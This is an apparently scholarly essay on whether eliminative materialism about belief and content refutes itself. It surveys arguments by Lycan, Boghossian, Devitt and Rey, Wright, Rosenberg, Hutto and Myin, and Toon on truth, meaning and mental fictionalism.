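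Suppose an eliminativist produces a valid argument from premises P₁, ..., Pₙ to the conclusion that nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. It follows that Granny does not want a beer and does not believe there is one under the sofa. Since the argument is valid, we cannot accept all its premises and also accept that Granny wants a beer. Logic does not determine which of these claims we should give up, so we have to ask which is the least plausible. Churchland made the same point about T, M and S, and Lycan uses it against him.

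Lycan thinks we can easily compare how certain the eliminativist's premises are with how certain it is that Granny wants a beer, even before we know exactly what the premises are. Scientists can tell us what happens in brains. To conclude from this that there are no beliefs, the eliminativist also needs a principle about when scientific findings show that something does not exist. One example is that if folk psychology explains little and does not fit with neuroscience, then the states it mentions are not real. Lycan considers this a philosophical principle, and he thinks such principles are poorly supported and rarely outlast the period in which people find them obvious. In his view, the principle can't be more certain than the claim that Granny wants a beer.

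Unlike the self-refutation charge, this argument doesn't need a premise linking assertion to belief, because nobody in the example, including Granny, has to assert anything.

One way around it is to argue for eliminativism without a philosophical premise. Ann Wilbur MacKenzie suggested to Lycan that linguists might discover by ordinary empirical methods that "S believes that p" entails something scientists could then show to be false. In Lycan's deliberately silly example, it entails that S has a live turtle in his brain. Since nobody does, it would follow that nobody believes anything.

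Lycan replies that the easier a claim is for scientists to refute, the less plausible it is that "believes" entails it. Scientists can easily refute the claim about the turtle, but it is absurd to suppose that "believes" entails it. It is much more plausible that someone who believes something is disposed to assert it, other things being equal, but scientists are unlikely to discover that people have no such dispositions. An intermediate claim, such as that the believer has some inner state with the right content, does no better, because behaviourists denied that beliefs required inner states without seeming to contradict themselves.

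Lycan also dismisses the comparison with alchemy, because alchemy was a theory that some people held, whereas everybody believes every day that somebody wants something. But everybody once believed every day that the sun moved across the sky, and Lycan allows that astronomers were right to correct them. He says that the astronomers had evidence, whereas an eliminativist has only evidence plus philosophy. The difference is smaller than he supposes, because astronomers could not simply see that the earth was turning. They also relied on some principle about which theories to accept, such as preferring a theory that explains more with less. If that principle counts as philosophy, Lycan's rule would have barred astronomers from correcting the belief that the sun moved. If it counts as science, an eliminativist can appeal to it too.

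But the astronomers could explain why the sun seems to move, and why careful observers had thought that it did. Eliminativists cannot yet explain in their own terms why Granny says she wants a beer, then looks under the sofa, and seems disappointed if there is nothing there. Until they can, it is far more reasonable to think that she wants a beer than to accept any principle that implies she does not. Lycan's argument is therefore strong at present, but largely because eliminativists lack the explanations that Baker also found missing, and a sufficiently good neuroscience could weaken it.

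Lycan describes one way both sides might be partly right. Physicists have discovered that a granite boulder is almost entirely empty space. In one sense, then, it is not solid, but it is still solid in the sense that matters to someone who kicks it. Scientists might likewise force us to distinguish an undemanding sense of "believe" from a more demanding one. Lycan doesn't think any argument has yet given us reason to make this distinction. If one did, an eliminativist could say that nobody has ever believed anything in the demanding sense, and she could believe what she was saying in the undemanding sense.

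## Boghossian against Devitt: whether one can deny that anything has meaning

Baker's argument depended on the premise that nobody means anything by her words unless she has beliefs, which Churchland refused to grant. In *The Status of Content*, Paul Boghossian (1990) instead asked what someone who denies that anything has meaning can say about sentences that ascribe meanings, such as "The Italian word 'neve' means snow". She might call them false or neither true nor false, and Boghossian argued that she contradicts herself either way. If he is right, her theory is like "there are no truths", which is false whether or not anybody asserts it. Baker's argument does not show this about the theory, even if it succeeds.

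### From beliefs to sentences

The kind of meaning at issue is a truth condition, which is whatever has to be so for a sentence or belief to be true. The truth condition of "The bridge is closed" is that the bridge is closed. Boghossian and his critics assume that a belief must have a truth condition, so if nothing has one, there are no beliefs.

An eliminativist might prefer to deny that beliefs have truth conditions but accept that sentences do, since her own theory consists of sentences. Boghossian thinks she cannot, because the most telling arguments against the content of beliefs are not specific to the mind. W. V. Quine, for example, argued that a speaker's behaviour does not settle whether her word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. If this is a reason to doubt that there are facts about what she is thinking of, it is equally a reason to doubt that there are any about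 what her words mean.

Crispin Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?*, gives another reason to think that words mean nothing if there are no beliefs or intentions. Words mean what they do by convention, and a convention is more than a regularity. People in Britain drive on the left partly because each expects the others to, whereas people blink at roughly the same rate without expecting anything of one another. A convention therefore seems to consist partly in what people believe and intend. Wright's argument does not depend on Paul Grice's stronger theory that the meaning of a word simply consists in certain intentions of the people who use it.

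Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, defends the coherence of eliminativism but agrees that doubts about mental content extend to language, in the sense that if beliefs have no truth conditions, sentences have none either. This concedes less to Baker than it may seem to, because words might still have some other feature that a future theory of language would describe. Devitt notes that Churchland had called for such a theory in 1981. In Devitt's view, an eliminativist can keep talking without treating her own words as gibberish, but she must accept that the sentence "There are no beliefs" has no truth condition.

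### Robust and deflationary truth

If "There are no beliefs" has no truth condition, it is hard to see how it could be true. Philosophers who doubt that there is content usually answer that "true" has a less demanding sense.

Truth is robust if it is a real property that sentences have because of what their words stand for and how the world is, and if it helps explain other things, such as why people who rely on true sentences tend to get where they are going. Truth is deflationary if calling "The bridge is closed" true only repeats that the bridge is closed. The word "true" is still useful on this view because it lets us agree with claims we cannot repeat. Someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture is can say that it is true, and someone who has lost count of Ann's statements to the police can say that they are all true.

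Eduardo Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad*, takes from Hartry Field a way of telling robust truth from deflationary truth. Suppose the bridge is closed, but English speakers had always used the word "closed" to mean open. If truth is robust, the sentence "The bridge is closed" would then have been false, because its truth depends partly on how people use their words. If truth is deflationary, to say that the sentence would have been false is only to say that the bridge would not have been closed. But the bridge would still have been closed however people used the word, so the sentence would still have been true.

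An eliminativist about content can't accept robust truth, which requires words to stand for things. She can apparently accept deflationary truth, and most eliminativists do.

### If every ascription of meaning is false

Boghossian calls a view irrealist if it holds that no real properties correspond to the central words of some area of talk. An irrealist can be an error theorist or a non-factualist, and philosophers have defended both positions in ethics. J. L. Mackie, who also worked out the logic of self-refutation, was an error theorist. He thought that moral judgments make claims about moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so ordinary moral thought is one large mistake. A. J. Ayer, a non-factualist, thought that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and that the word "wrongly" is like a tone of horror, adding nothing that could be true or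 false.

Let S be the sentence "The bridge is closed", and let A be the sentence "S has the truth condition that the bridge is closed". An error theorist about content says that every sentence that ascribes a truth condition to anything is false, including A. Boghossian argues against her roughly as follows.

1. Every sentence that ascribes a truth condition is false.
2. A ascribes a truth condition to S, so A is false.
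3. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world fails to meet.
4. So A has a truth condition, namely that S has the truth condition that the bridge is closed.
5. Let A′ be the sentence that ascribes this truth condition to A. By step 4, A′ is true.
6. But A′ ascribes a truth condition, so by step 1 it is false.
7. So A′ is both true and false.

The argument relies only on a literal reading of "false" in step 1 and on what a sentence must be like to be false. It does not require anyone to have asserted or believed the error theory. An error theory about ethics faces no similar objection, because a sentence can be false without being morally good or bad.

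### If ascriptions of meaning are neither true nor false

The non-factualist tries to avoid this by denying that A is the kind of sentence that can be false. Boghossian takes her to hold that the words "has the truth condition that the bridge is closed" do not name a property, and that sentences containing them, such as A, have no truth conditions. He argues that these two claims require incompatible ideas of truth.

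1. The words "has the truth condition that the bridge is closed" do not name a property.
2. Whether S is true depends on what truth condition S has and on whether the bridge is closed.
3. By step 1, there is no fact about what truth condition S has. So there is no fact about whether S is true, even if everyone can see the barrier across the bridge.
4. The same goes for every other sentence, so "true" does not name a property, and truth is deflationary.
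5. A has no truth condition.
6. But A is a perfectly good declarative sentence. If truth were deflationary, "A is true" would only repeat A, and A would have a truth condition as trivially as S does.
7. So truth is not deflationary, and "true" names a property.
8. Steps 4 and 7 contradict each other.

Boghossian credits Wright with the idea behind step 3. If truth conditions are not real characteristics of sentences, a complete list of the real characteristics of everything would not settle what any sentence's truth condition is. The list would therefore not settle which sentences are true, so being true would not be a real characteristic either.

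A non-factualist about ethics again avoids this problem. She can say that truth is robust and that moral sentences lack it, because whether stealing is wrong has no bearing on whether "The bridge is closed" is true. Content is different because the truth of every sentence depends partly on its content.

### Devitt's austere eliminativist

Devitt thinks that both derivations make the same mistake as the simple argument from asserting a thing to believing it, because they start by describing the eliminativist in terms that she wants to give up. To bring this out, he imagines an austere eliminativist, who does not call anything true or false in any sense. She can still assert that the bridge is closed, or that no sentence has a truth condition, but she never says of a sentence that it is true or that it is false. (According to Devitt, Karl Popper wrote in something close to this way before he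 learned of Alfred Tarski's work on truth.)

She will want to say that there is something wrong with A, but she will not say that it is false. Her successor vocabulary, the terms she would use in place of "belief", "assertion" and "truth", has to include some word for sentences that do not meet the standard that the best sentences of science meet. Devitt uses the letter B, for "bad". In place of the first step of the error-theory argument she says:

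Every sentence that ascribes a truth condition is bad.

The contradiction no longer arises, because nothing said so far suggests that a bad sentence must have a truth condition. If she explained language in terms of evidence, for instance, "bad" might mean that observation counts against the sentence. Similarly, a non-factualist can say that the standard doesn't apply to sentences like A, so A is neither good nor bad.

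Devitt also argues that an eliminativist who accepts deflationary truth gains nothing by using it to state an error theory. When we call "The bridge is closed" false in the deflationary sense, we are describing the bridge, not the sentence, as we would be if we said that it has four words. An error theory is supposed to describe what is wrong with certain sentences, and the deflationary "false" cannot be used to do this. If an eliminativist says in that sense that every sentence ascribing a truth condition is false, she has only repeated her theory that nothing has a truth condition, and has not explained what is wrong with the sentences that conflict with it.

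But suppose she says it anyway. Devitt argues that she still does not contradict herself, provided that she distinguishes robust truth, which she denies, from deflationary truth, which she accepts. She can then call the sentence "S has a *robust* truth condition" false in the deflationary sense. The sentence is false in that sense simply because S has no robust truth condition, and it can be false without having one itself, so the third step of the argument fails.

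Boghossian had tried to rule this out in a footnote, saying that truth is either robust or deflationary and that accepting both would be a pun on the word. Devitt replies that the eliminativist can use two words, "r-true" and "d-true", and say that nothing is r-true. She need not decide which one the English word "true" has always meant. This seems to answer the argument against the error theory completely, and Boghossian came to accept it.

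### The second exchange

Boghossian replied in "The Status of Content Revisited", printed directly after Devitt's paper. Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, report that Boghossian admitted that Devitt's criticism of the argument against the deflationary error theory was "strictly correct". But he also gave a new argument. If the eliminativist thinks that no sentence has a robust truth condition, she must think that A has none. The non-factualist says the same about A, so whatever is wrong with non-factualism is also wrong with eliminativism.

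Devitt and Georges Rey accept the inference and deny that anything is wrong with non-factualism. Devitt had conceded in passing in 1990 that it was contradictory, a concession they now call careless. They think Boghossian goes wrong in moving from the sixth step to the seventh. The sixth step shows that a non-factualist who says that A has no truth condition must be using "truth condition" in the robust sense, but it does not follow that there is such a thing as robust truth. When an atheist says that nobody is divine, she uses "divine" in its full religious sense without implying that divinity is a property that anything could have. The non-factualist can likewise use "robustly true" to say that no sentence is robustly true.

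This reply is simpler than Devitt's earlier one, and probably stronger, because it does not depend on a successor vocabulary that nobody has worked out. Devitt and Rey use it to sort out the three things that Boghossian thought an eliminativist might say about ascriptions of robust truth conditions:

| What she might say about such an ascription | Is it coherent? | Is she committed to it? |
|---|---|---|
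| It is false in the deflationary sense. | Yes | Yes |
| It is false in the robust sense. | No | No |
| It has no robust truth condition, and its predicate names no property. | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the only incoherent one, and they see no reason why an eliminativist would choose it. A sentence that is not robustly true need not be robustly false. A stone is neither true nor false, and an eliminativist thinks the same of sentences, in the robust sense of "true" and "false".

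Boghossian argued separately that the austere eliminativist's position is necessarily false, because every declarative sentence must have a truth condition in the deflationary sense. Devitt and Rey answer that this assumes a satisfactory deflationary notion of truth, which the austere eliminativist doubts exists. She has some reason for doubt. If we accept every instance of "'S' is true if and only if S", we get a contradiction from "This sentence is not true", so the notion has to be restricted. But logicians know several ways of restricting it, and someone who understands "The bridge is closed" has little reason to reject the word "true" if it merely lets her say the same thing again. Devitt and Rey find austerity unlikely. Its purpose is to show that eliminativism does not depend on any notion of truth, and an eliminativist who is convinced of this can go back to using the deflationary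 one.

Boghossian thought that deflationism itself could not be stated coherently. Part of his reason was that a deflationist must say that any word with the grammar and role of a predicate refers to a property, but she also says that "true" does not. Devitt and Rey see no reason why she should make the first claim. *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* (1994) offers her a formulation that does not mention properties, on which the only important use of "true" is to express generalisations that we could not express otherwise, such as the one about Ann's statements.

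### Talking about meaning without facts about meaning

Many who doubt that there are facts about content still want to talk about it. Wright describes a concessive eliminativist, who thinks that only material things are real but still says things like "Maria believes it is raining", because such talk is useful and she sees no prospect of replacing it. She denies only that such talk describes anything. If Boghossian's argument against non-factualism worked, it would refute her position.

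Wright thinks Boghossian's argument fails because it uses "names a property" in two senses. He suggests that the non-factualist reserve the word "true" for sentences that represent real matters of fact, and call a sentence "correct" if it meets the accepted standards for asserting sentences of its kind. "Snow is white" may be true, whereas "Maria believes it is raining" is at best correct. The non-factualist can then say without contradiction both that "true" does not name a property, meaning that sentences such as "S is true" are only correct, and that it does name one, meaning that some correct sentences are not true.

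We could produce a conflict by adding the premise that there is a real fact about whether a sentence is true or only correct. But she has good reason to reject that premise, because whether something is the kind of sentence that can be true depends on what sort of content it has, and she thinks there are no facts about content.

Wright points out, though, that this escape weakens her position. Non-factualism is a claim about which sentences can be true, so by her own account it is only correct, not true. Opinions about what is funny are perhaps correct in the same way, and two people who disagree about a joke need not think either is mistaken. If non-factualism has no more authority than this, someone could weigh all the arguments for it and reject it without making a mistake. This brings it close to undermining itself, though it doesn't make it contradictory.

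Barrio also finds no contradiction in calling sentences about minds and meanings true while denying that there are mental or semantic contents. He adds that Boghossian's argument, if sound, would prove that truth consists in correspondence between language and the world, which he says there is no a priori reason to accept. Barrio's position is consistent if truth is deflationary, but it is not a form of eliminativism. To call "Maria believes it is raining" true in the deflationary sense is to say that Maria believes it is raining. Someone who says this and also denies that there are contents still accepts that Maria has a belief, and rejects only a philosophical account of belief.

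Miraglia (1995), in *A Note on Truth, Deflationism and Irrealism*, locates the ambiguity in the phrase "has a truth condition". In a trivial sense every declarative sentence has one, since we can always write "S is true if and only if" followed by S itself. But when Ayer said that moral sentences are neither true nor false, he meant that they have a different function from sentences that state facts. The non-factualist can therefore agree that a sentence has a truth condition in the trivial sense and still deny that its function is to state a fact.

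Miraglia argues that robust truth would not help anyone draw this distinction. He imagines a philosopher who can infallibly detect which properties exist. The philosopher finds that nothing has the property of being wrong and that nothing has the property of being a winged horse. This does not tell him why "There is a winged horse in the field" should be false while "Lying is wrong" is neither true nor false. To decide that, he would have to find out what people are doing when they say these things.

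This is persuasive about ethics, but it is much less clear that a non-factualist about content can use it. Ayer could say that moral sentences express feelings, whereas factual sentences express beliefs. Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?*, points out that someone who thinks there are no facts about beliefs and feelings can't explain the difference this way. Nor can the non-factualist easily treat belief as a useful fiction, as we might when we predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. Treating something as if it had wants is itself an attitude, and the non-factualist would have to admit that at least this attitude is real. So the non-factualist needs to explain what different sentences are for without mentioning attitudes, and Baker said the eliminativist needed a similar account of assertion.

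### What "bad" could mean

Devitt says that finding a meaning for "bad" is a tiny part of the problem of finding a new theory of language, and the least of the eliminativist's worries. But sentences that ascribe truth conditions must count as bad under that meaning, while the sentences of physics and of eliminativism itself must count as good. The standard for good and bad also can't just be truth under another name.

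Usefulness does not meet these requirements, because by that standard sentences about beliefs and meanings are among the best we have. "Maria believes it is raining" helps us predict that she will take an umbrella, and "'Neve' means snow" helps an English skier read an Italian weather forecast.

A second possibility is to look at what makes speakers accept or reject a sentence. Devitt and Rey mention Quine's behaviourist theory of language as one serious attempt to do without truth conditions. On a simple version, "The bridge is closed" is good if competent speakers standing in front of the bridge would assent to it. We can describe this in terms of light reaching their eyes and sounds leaving their mouths, so it does not seem to depend on truth. But almost everyone who knows Italian would assent to "'Neve' means snow", so the eliminativist needs a standard other than assent.

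She would do better to appeal to prediction. Suppose we feed some figures into a theory, it generates others, and a computer compares these with the figures that a thermometer or a voltmeter prints out. The computer only has to check whether two strings of digits match. We might call a set of sentences good if it generates many matching figures from a few principles. Physics does extremely well by this standard. Ordinary talk about belief does badly because it generates hardly any figures, which fits Churchland's complaint that folk psychology explains too little.

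So the eliminativist has at least the outline of a standard that does not mention truth. One might object that we care about matching figures only because they are evidence that a theory is true. The eliminativist can answer that we care because engineers who use theories whose figures match build bridges that stay up.

Her own theory raises a harder problem, because "No sentence has a truth condition" does not predict any thermometer reading. She may reply that it belongs to a larger body of science that makes excellent predictions without mentioning truth conditions. But leaving truth conditions out of a science does not imply that there are none. To reach that conclusion, she also needs the kind of philosophical principle that Lycan distrusted. Adding such a principle does not improve the predictions, so by the standard we have just given her, she has no reason to accept it.

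She may find a better standard. But it will have to apply to abstract claims about what exists as well as to claims about bridges and thermometers, and we have the least idea of what could replace truth for the abstract ones.

### Incoherent, or only implausible

Devitt thinks that if she never finds such a standard, this counts against her theory, perhaps heavily, but only by making it implausible. Nobody has described language without truth conditions, but that does not prove that nobody could. He and Rey compare Boghossian's argument with older attempts to settle questions of geometry and physics without looking at the world, some of which later discoveries overturned. They say that if our thoughts do have truth conditions, this is a substantial fact about the world, and it would be surprising if we could establish it so easily.

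In his 2002 paper, Wright argues that the missing account is a more serious problem than this. The eliminativist says that ordinary psychology is massively false, and Wright asks how she can say even this if there is no content.

For one thing, the eliminativist has to tell us which sentences she is talking about. She could list those that contain the word "believes", but that would leave out Italian sentences with "crede". We know that the Italian sentences belong on the list because they mean the same sort of thing as the English ones, and the eliminativist denies that sentences mean anything.

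Wright's other point is that whether a statement is true depends on what it says. A deflationist may reply that she needs only the principle that "The bridge is closed" is true if and only if the bridge is closed, which does not mention what the sentence says. Wright answers that the principle holds only because the sentence says that the bridge is closed. This is not quite fair to the deflationist, whose notion of truth does not depend on how people use their words. But Barrio notes that deflationists apply the notion only to sentences that they already understand. Other deflationists can appeal to content to explain this understanding, but an eliminativist must explain it without mentioning content, perhaps by describing how speakers verify a sentence and what they infer from it.

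The eliminativist might say that her theory already has many gaps and that two more make little difference. Wright replies that these two are unusual. Many people have faith that science will one day fill the gaps in a theory they hold, but the eliminativist also needs faith that she has a theory. Until somebody explains how a sentence could make a claim without having content, she has, on her own view, no good reason to think that "Ordinary psychology is massively false" makes one. Wright concludes that she can't rationally accept it.

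This may be slightly too strong. Archaeologists were confident that the Linear B tablets from Crete carried writing long before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952, because the signs recurred in orderly patterns. Similarly, an eliminativist can point out that people draw conclusions from her sentence, treat it as incompatible with other sentences and argue about it, as they do with the sentences of physics but not with gibberish. This gives her some reason to think that her theory is more than gibberish, though not that it is right.

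Wright and Devitt disagree less than they appear to. Devitt asks whether eliminativism about content could be correct, and nothing in Boghossian's argument shows that it couldn't be. Wright asks whether anyone could reasonably hold it now. He argues that the view currently undermines itself, which doesn't mean that it is incoherent. He also allows that an account of content without intentions would change whether the view undermines itself.

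Devitt adds that believers in truth conditions should not be complacent, because they have found it very hard to explain in physical terms how words come to stand for things. But unlike the eliminativist, they can still use truth conditions to say what their theory claims and what would make it wrong, even if they cannot explain how sentences come to have truth conditions.

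## Rosenberg, Hutto and Toon: attempts to state the theory without belief

Theorists can usually say of their own theory, "I believe this theory, and it is true". An eliminativist needs a replacement for both the claim to believe the theory and the claim that it is true. In 1981 Churchland could only imagine what the replacements might be. Some later philosophers have looked for them in evolutionary theory. Others have denied less, so that they need fewer replacements, or have kept the word "believe" but treated talk of belief as make-believe.

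### Churchland's imagined futures

At the end of his paper, Churchland described three futures in which people no longer explain one another's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. He offered them as speculations, to weaken the feeling that we could not do without folk psychology.

In the first future, sentences are only projections of brain states. Neuroscientists describe those states as shapes in an abstract space, and laws describe how the shapes move and affect one another. Ordinary people might learn this vocabulary well enough to describe themselves with it. Instead of saying "I believe the bridge is closed", a woman would report which shape her brain was in. This vocabulary would replace "I believe" but not "it is true". Someone who thinks the bridge is open has a brain state with a shape too, and we would still want to know which of them to listen to.

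In the second, scientists discover that the structures our brains use to organise perception could also handle a system of communication far more complex than any natural language. They design one, and within two generations everybody on earth uses it. Its strings of signs, which Churchland calls "übersatzen", are neither true nor false, and nothing like logical entailment holds between them. People ascribe "übersatzenal attitudes" to one another instead of beliefs. A theorist might then say that she has an approving attitude to a certain übersatz, and that this übersatz has virtue V. Until we know what V is, we can't tell whether she is just using new words for believing something true. But Churchland says the new system would make people much better at evaluating what they know, which suggests that an übersatz with V fits the world better than one without it.

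The third future does away with language. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a cable of about 200 million nerve fibres. Churchland assumes that each fibre can be in one of two states each second, so the cable can carry 2 × 10⁸ bits per second. He estimates that spoken English carries fewer than 500 bits per second, less than 1/400,000 as much. Perhaps surgeons could connect two people's brains in a similar way, using implants that send and receive microwaves. Churchland thought this would greatly help hockey teams and ballet companies. People might stop speaking, and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity that contained no sentences or arguments.

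People connected in this way might have no beliefs, but they would not have the theory that there are none, at least not in a form that anyone could state or defend, so their libraries could not include Churchland's paper. The number of bits does not help, because it measures how many different signals a channel can carry, not whether any of them means anything. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000) complain that Churchland gives no clear argument that his promise of a replacement can be kept. He had claimed only that a replacement was possible, but nobody in the possible futures he describes says what is good about eliminativism.

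### Rosenberg's rats

Alexander Rosenberg thinks that neuroscientists have begun to keep the promise. In *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022), he describes cells in and around a rat's hippocampus that fire according to where the rat is, which way it is facing and how fast it is moving. By recording which cells fire, and in what order, neuroscientists can tell where the rat is and predict which of two paths it will take, without any hypothesis about what it believes. Rosenberg concludes that the firing does everything that a belief about the rat's surroundings was supposed to do, although it isn't about anything. Human brains contain the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so he thinks that people have no beliefs either.

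Experiments on how rats find their way tell us little about what happens when a person thinks that 2 is the only even prime, which is one of Rosenberg's examples of a supposed belief. The claim that the firing isn't about anything is also doubtful. *Rosenberg responds to his critics* (2009), a rejoinder to an earlier defence of his view, objected that he had inferred this from the fact that information in the brain does not take the form of sentences. But a state can be directed at something without making a statement about it, as a person can point at a tree without saying anything about it.

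Rosenberg's 2022 paper contains an answer to this. He accepts that neuroscientists call the firing a "representation", but he thinks they mean only that the firing correlates or shares a structure with something outside the animal, and that the brain exploits this relation to produce successful behaviour. He takes this analysis from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Similarly, he uses "information" only for the way one event changes the probability of another.

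Suppose a rat is in the right arm of a maze, but its cells fire in the pattern that normally goes with the left arm, so it turns the wrong way and misses its food. Many philosophers would say that the cells misrepresented where the rat was. Rosenberg would say that a correlation on which the rat's brain relies had broken down. Both descriptions fit the facts, and some naturalists hold that for a simple creature's brain state to be about something is just for the brain to rely on such a correlation. If they are right, Rosenberg has explained aboutness in rats rather than eliminated it. He points out that Shea sets aside several features of ordinary belief, including consciousness and the giving of reasons to other people. But setting them aside as a separate subject does not amount to denying that anything has them.

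Other critics say that they can tell whether their thoughts are about anything by noticing it as they think, without help from neuroscience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson ask their readers to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". This sounds like nonsense until the listener learns that "dog" is also a verb meaning to follow, and then hears it as saying that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think that the second experience has a content that the first lacked. Rosenberg replies that the two experiences differ only in their mental images. This seems inadequate, because an image of some dogs in a line would suit many other sentences, whereas someone who has understood this one can say which dogs are following which. Rosenberg accepts that we use such behaviour to decide what people are thinking, and concludes that the content is not in the experience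 itself. He may be right, but the content could still consist partly in what the listener is able to do next.

Rosenberg calls the aboutness of thought an illusion. Broad would have objected that an illusion involves a misjudgment, which is a mental state. Rosenberg answers in a footnote that by "illusion" he means behaviour that does not match the creature's surroundings. When a bird flies into a window, for example, we can say that it flew as it would through open air, without saying what it thought. Broad's opponent needed this kind of explanation, which describes an illusion without mentioning a mental state. It is harder to apply to people who say that their thoughts are about things, because their words' failure to match anything is an error only if words are supposed to match something.

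### Signals, and truth spelled backwards

Rosenberg accepts that he must give a new account of language. He cannot use Grice's theory of meaning, or John Searle's view that marks and noises get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them. He starts instead from signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how conventions could arise. Brian Skyrms later showed how such games could work without conscious thought.

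Here is a simple example. Hawks and snakes threaten a pair of animals equally often. One animal keeps watch and gives either a high call or a low one. The other cannot see the danger, and either hides under a bush, which works against hawks, or climbs a rock, which works against snakes. At first both behave at random, and the second animal does the right thing half the time. But whenever it does, both animals survive and become slightly more likely to do the same again. In the end the first may give the high call only for hawks, and the second may always hide when it hears one. (It would work just as well the other way round.) A high call now raises the probability of a hawk from ½ to 1, and so carries

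log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

of information. Neither animal needs to have intended anything. With proofs and computer simulations, Skyrms showed that signalling can emerge in this way even among microorganisms.

Rosenberg thinks human language developed from such signals, because groups that coordinated their hunting and scavenging well were more likely to survive. On this account, someone who asserts a theory produces sounds or marks that selection and learning have shaped to affect what other people do. This improves on Churchland's promise. In particular, it weakens Wright's argument that words cannot have conventional meanings unless people have expectations and intentions, since the animals' calls are conventional and may involve neither.

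But if the high call means that there is a hawk, then something has content, and Rosenberg has to give up the claim that nothing does. If it doesn't, then he has explained how noises help animals coordinate, but not how he could claim anything by writing that no thought is about anything. It isn't obvious what activity a philosophy paper would help its readers coordinate. He also holds that words can be very useful and yet badly misleading about the world. He thinks this is true of colour words and of "belief" itself, without which he thinks our ancestors could not have cooperated as they did. So he needs some standard other than usefulness to say that his own theory is better than folk psychology.

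The obvious way to endorse the theory without appealing to belief is to call it true. Rosenberg is suspicious of the word because philosophers have failed for a century to solve paradoxes such as that of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars. He thinks Boghossian's argument assumes that we know more about truth than we do. He could adopt a deflationary account of truth, but he sees that this would not help him explain why neuroscience succeeds where folk psychology fails. He therefore suggests that we postulate properties, as scientists do. "Eurt" would be whatever explains the success of theories that predict more and more, with increasing precision, and "eslaf" would be whatever explains the weakness of theories that have not improved in thousands of years. The next task would then be to find out what these properties are.

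This takes us a little further than the austere eliminativist's "bad", because Rosenberg has said what the property must explain, much as Gregor Mendel wrote about hereditary factors before anyone knew what they were made of. But we already have a good candidate for eurt. The theory that a microbe causes cholera is good at predicting who will fall ill, and the natural explanation is that a microbe does cause cholera and that this is what the theory says. If so, eurt is robust truth, and the theory has content. Rosenberg says that he would gladly adopt a coherent account of truth if philosophers found one. He could not adopt this one without abandoning his claim that nothing has content, and he doesn't suggest another.

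Feser (2013) agrees with Rosenberg that anyone who thinks that only what science describes is real must deny that thoughts are about anything. He considers this denial incoherent and concludes that science does not describe everything that is real. Rosenberg had replied to the charge of incoherence in "Eliminativism without Tears", but Feser points out that half of that paper consists of arguments for eliminativism, as though strong enough arguments would guarantee that it can be made coherent. Arguing this way is more reasonable than Feser allows. People were right to suspect a mistake in Zeno's proof that nothing moves before anyone had found it, because they had such good evidence of motion. But the evidence that no thought is about anything is nowhere near as good.

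### Denying less

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin also begin from the difficulty of explaining content in physical terms, which they call the hard problem of content. They distinguish content from covariation. The number of rings in a tree's trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings cannot misrepresent that age. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutto and Myin think that most of the inner states that cognitive scientists call representations are probably like this, and that nobody will find a natural explanation of how they could have content. Their alternative, radical enactivism, explains basic cognition by how a creature interacts with its surroundings. On this view, someone can reach for a cup without having anything inside her that represents it.

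But they still attribute content to people who have learned a language, so they can say "I believe this theory, and it is true" and mean it literally. The general self-refutation objection assumes that if a theory is true, nothing has what it denies. That holds for global elimination, which denies a kind of mental state to everything, including the theorist. Their theory is a local elimination, which denies it only to a certain class of things. Local elimination is not suspicious in general, since a botanist can say that plants have no beliefs without refuting herself.

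Hutto and Myin have to explain why language users differ from rats. If the hard problem is a reason to deny that rats have content, it may also be a reason to deny that sentences do, as Boghossian warned. They could answer that people correct one another's use of words, whereas nobody corrects the neurons in a rat's hippocampus. This seems promising, but they would also have to explain how children who begin without content acquire it by joining in this practice. Churchland asked a similar question about how infants acquire propositional attitudes.

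Planning is also difficult to explain without inner representations, and some of their defenders think no theory can do it. Rosenberg's rats choose between paths before taking either. It is natural to suppose that something in the rat represents the path ahead, and radical enactivists need another explanation of the choice.

### Make-believe about belief

Wallace's *Mental Fictionalism* addresses readers who find the arguments for eliminativism fairly persuasive but are put off by the view itself. Mental fictionalists say these readers can keep talking about beliefs as long as they do not take this talk literally. Toon explains how this might work in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, a chapter in a 2022 collection he edited with Tamás Demeter and Ted Parent, and gives a longer defence in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023).

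When we say that George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him, we pretend that he is carrying something. We are really asserting that he is overdrawn, lies awake at night and so on, and this is false if he has just won the lottery. Toon thinks that "Tom believes that the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03" works in the same way. We pretend that Tom has a notebook inside him with the time written in it. We are really asserting that he behaves accordingly, for example that he hurries if it is already 12.02 and says "12.03" if someone asks him when the train leaves. We can also say that a dog knows where it lives, although the metaphor suits a dog less well because a dog can't tell us its address.

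So "I believe this theory, and it is true" comes to mean something like "I behave as if I had this theory written down inside me, and it is true". The second half keeps its literal meaning because Toon accepts that public sentences are literally true or false. He calls it misleading to say simply that fictionalists deny the existence of mental states. They deny that there are representations inside people's heads, but accept the patterns of behaviour that our talk of beliefs describes. Many philosophers would say that having a belief just is behaving, or being disposed to behave, in such a pattern. Toon escapes the ordinary self-refutation charge partly because he has not eliminated beliefs in the sense that assertion might require.

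But he faces another charge, which critics call cognitive collapse. Richard Joyce discussed it in 2013 as the threat of "fictionalist suicide".

1. Nobody literally has thoughts, and people who talk about thoughts are engaging in make-believe.
2. To engage in make-believe, one has to imagine something.
3. To imagine something is to have a thought.
4. So if anyone engages in make-believe, somebody literally has thoughts.

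Toon admits that this is more worrying than the charge against eliminativism. An eliminativist says only that there are no mental states, and any trouble comes from her saying it. A fictionalist adds that people engage in make-believe, so if steps 2 and 3 are right, her theory contradicts itself whether or not anybody asserts it.

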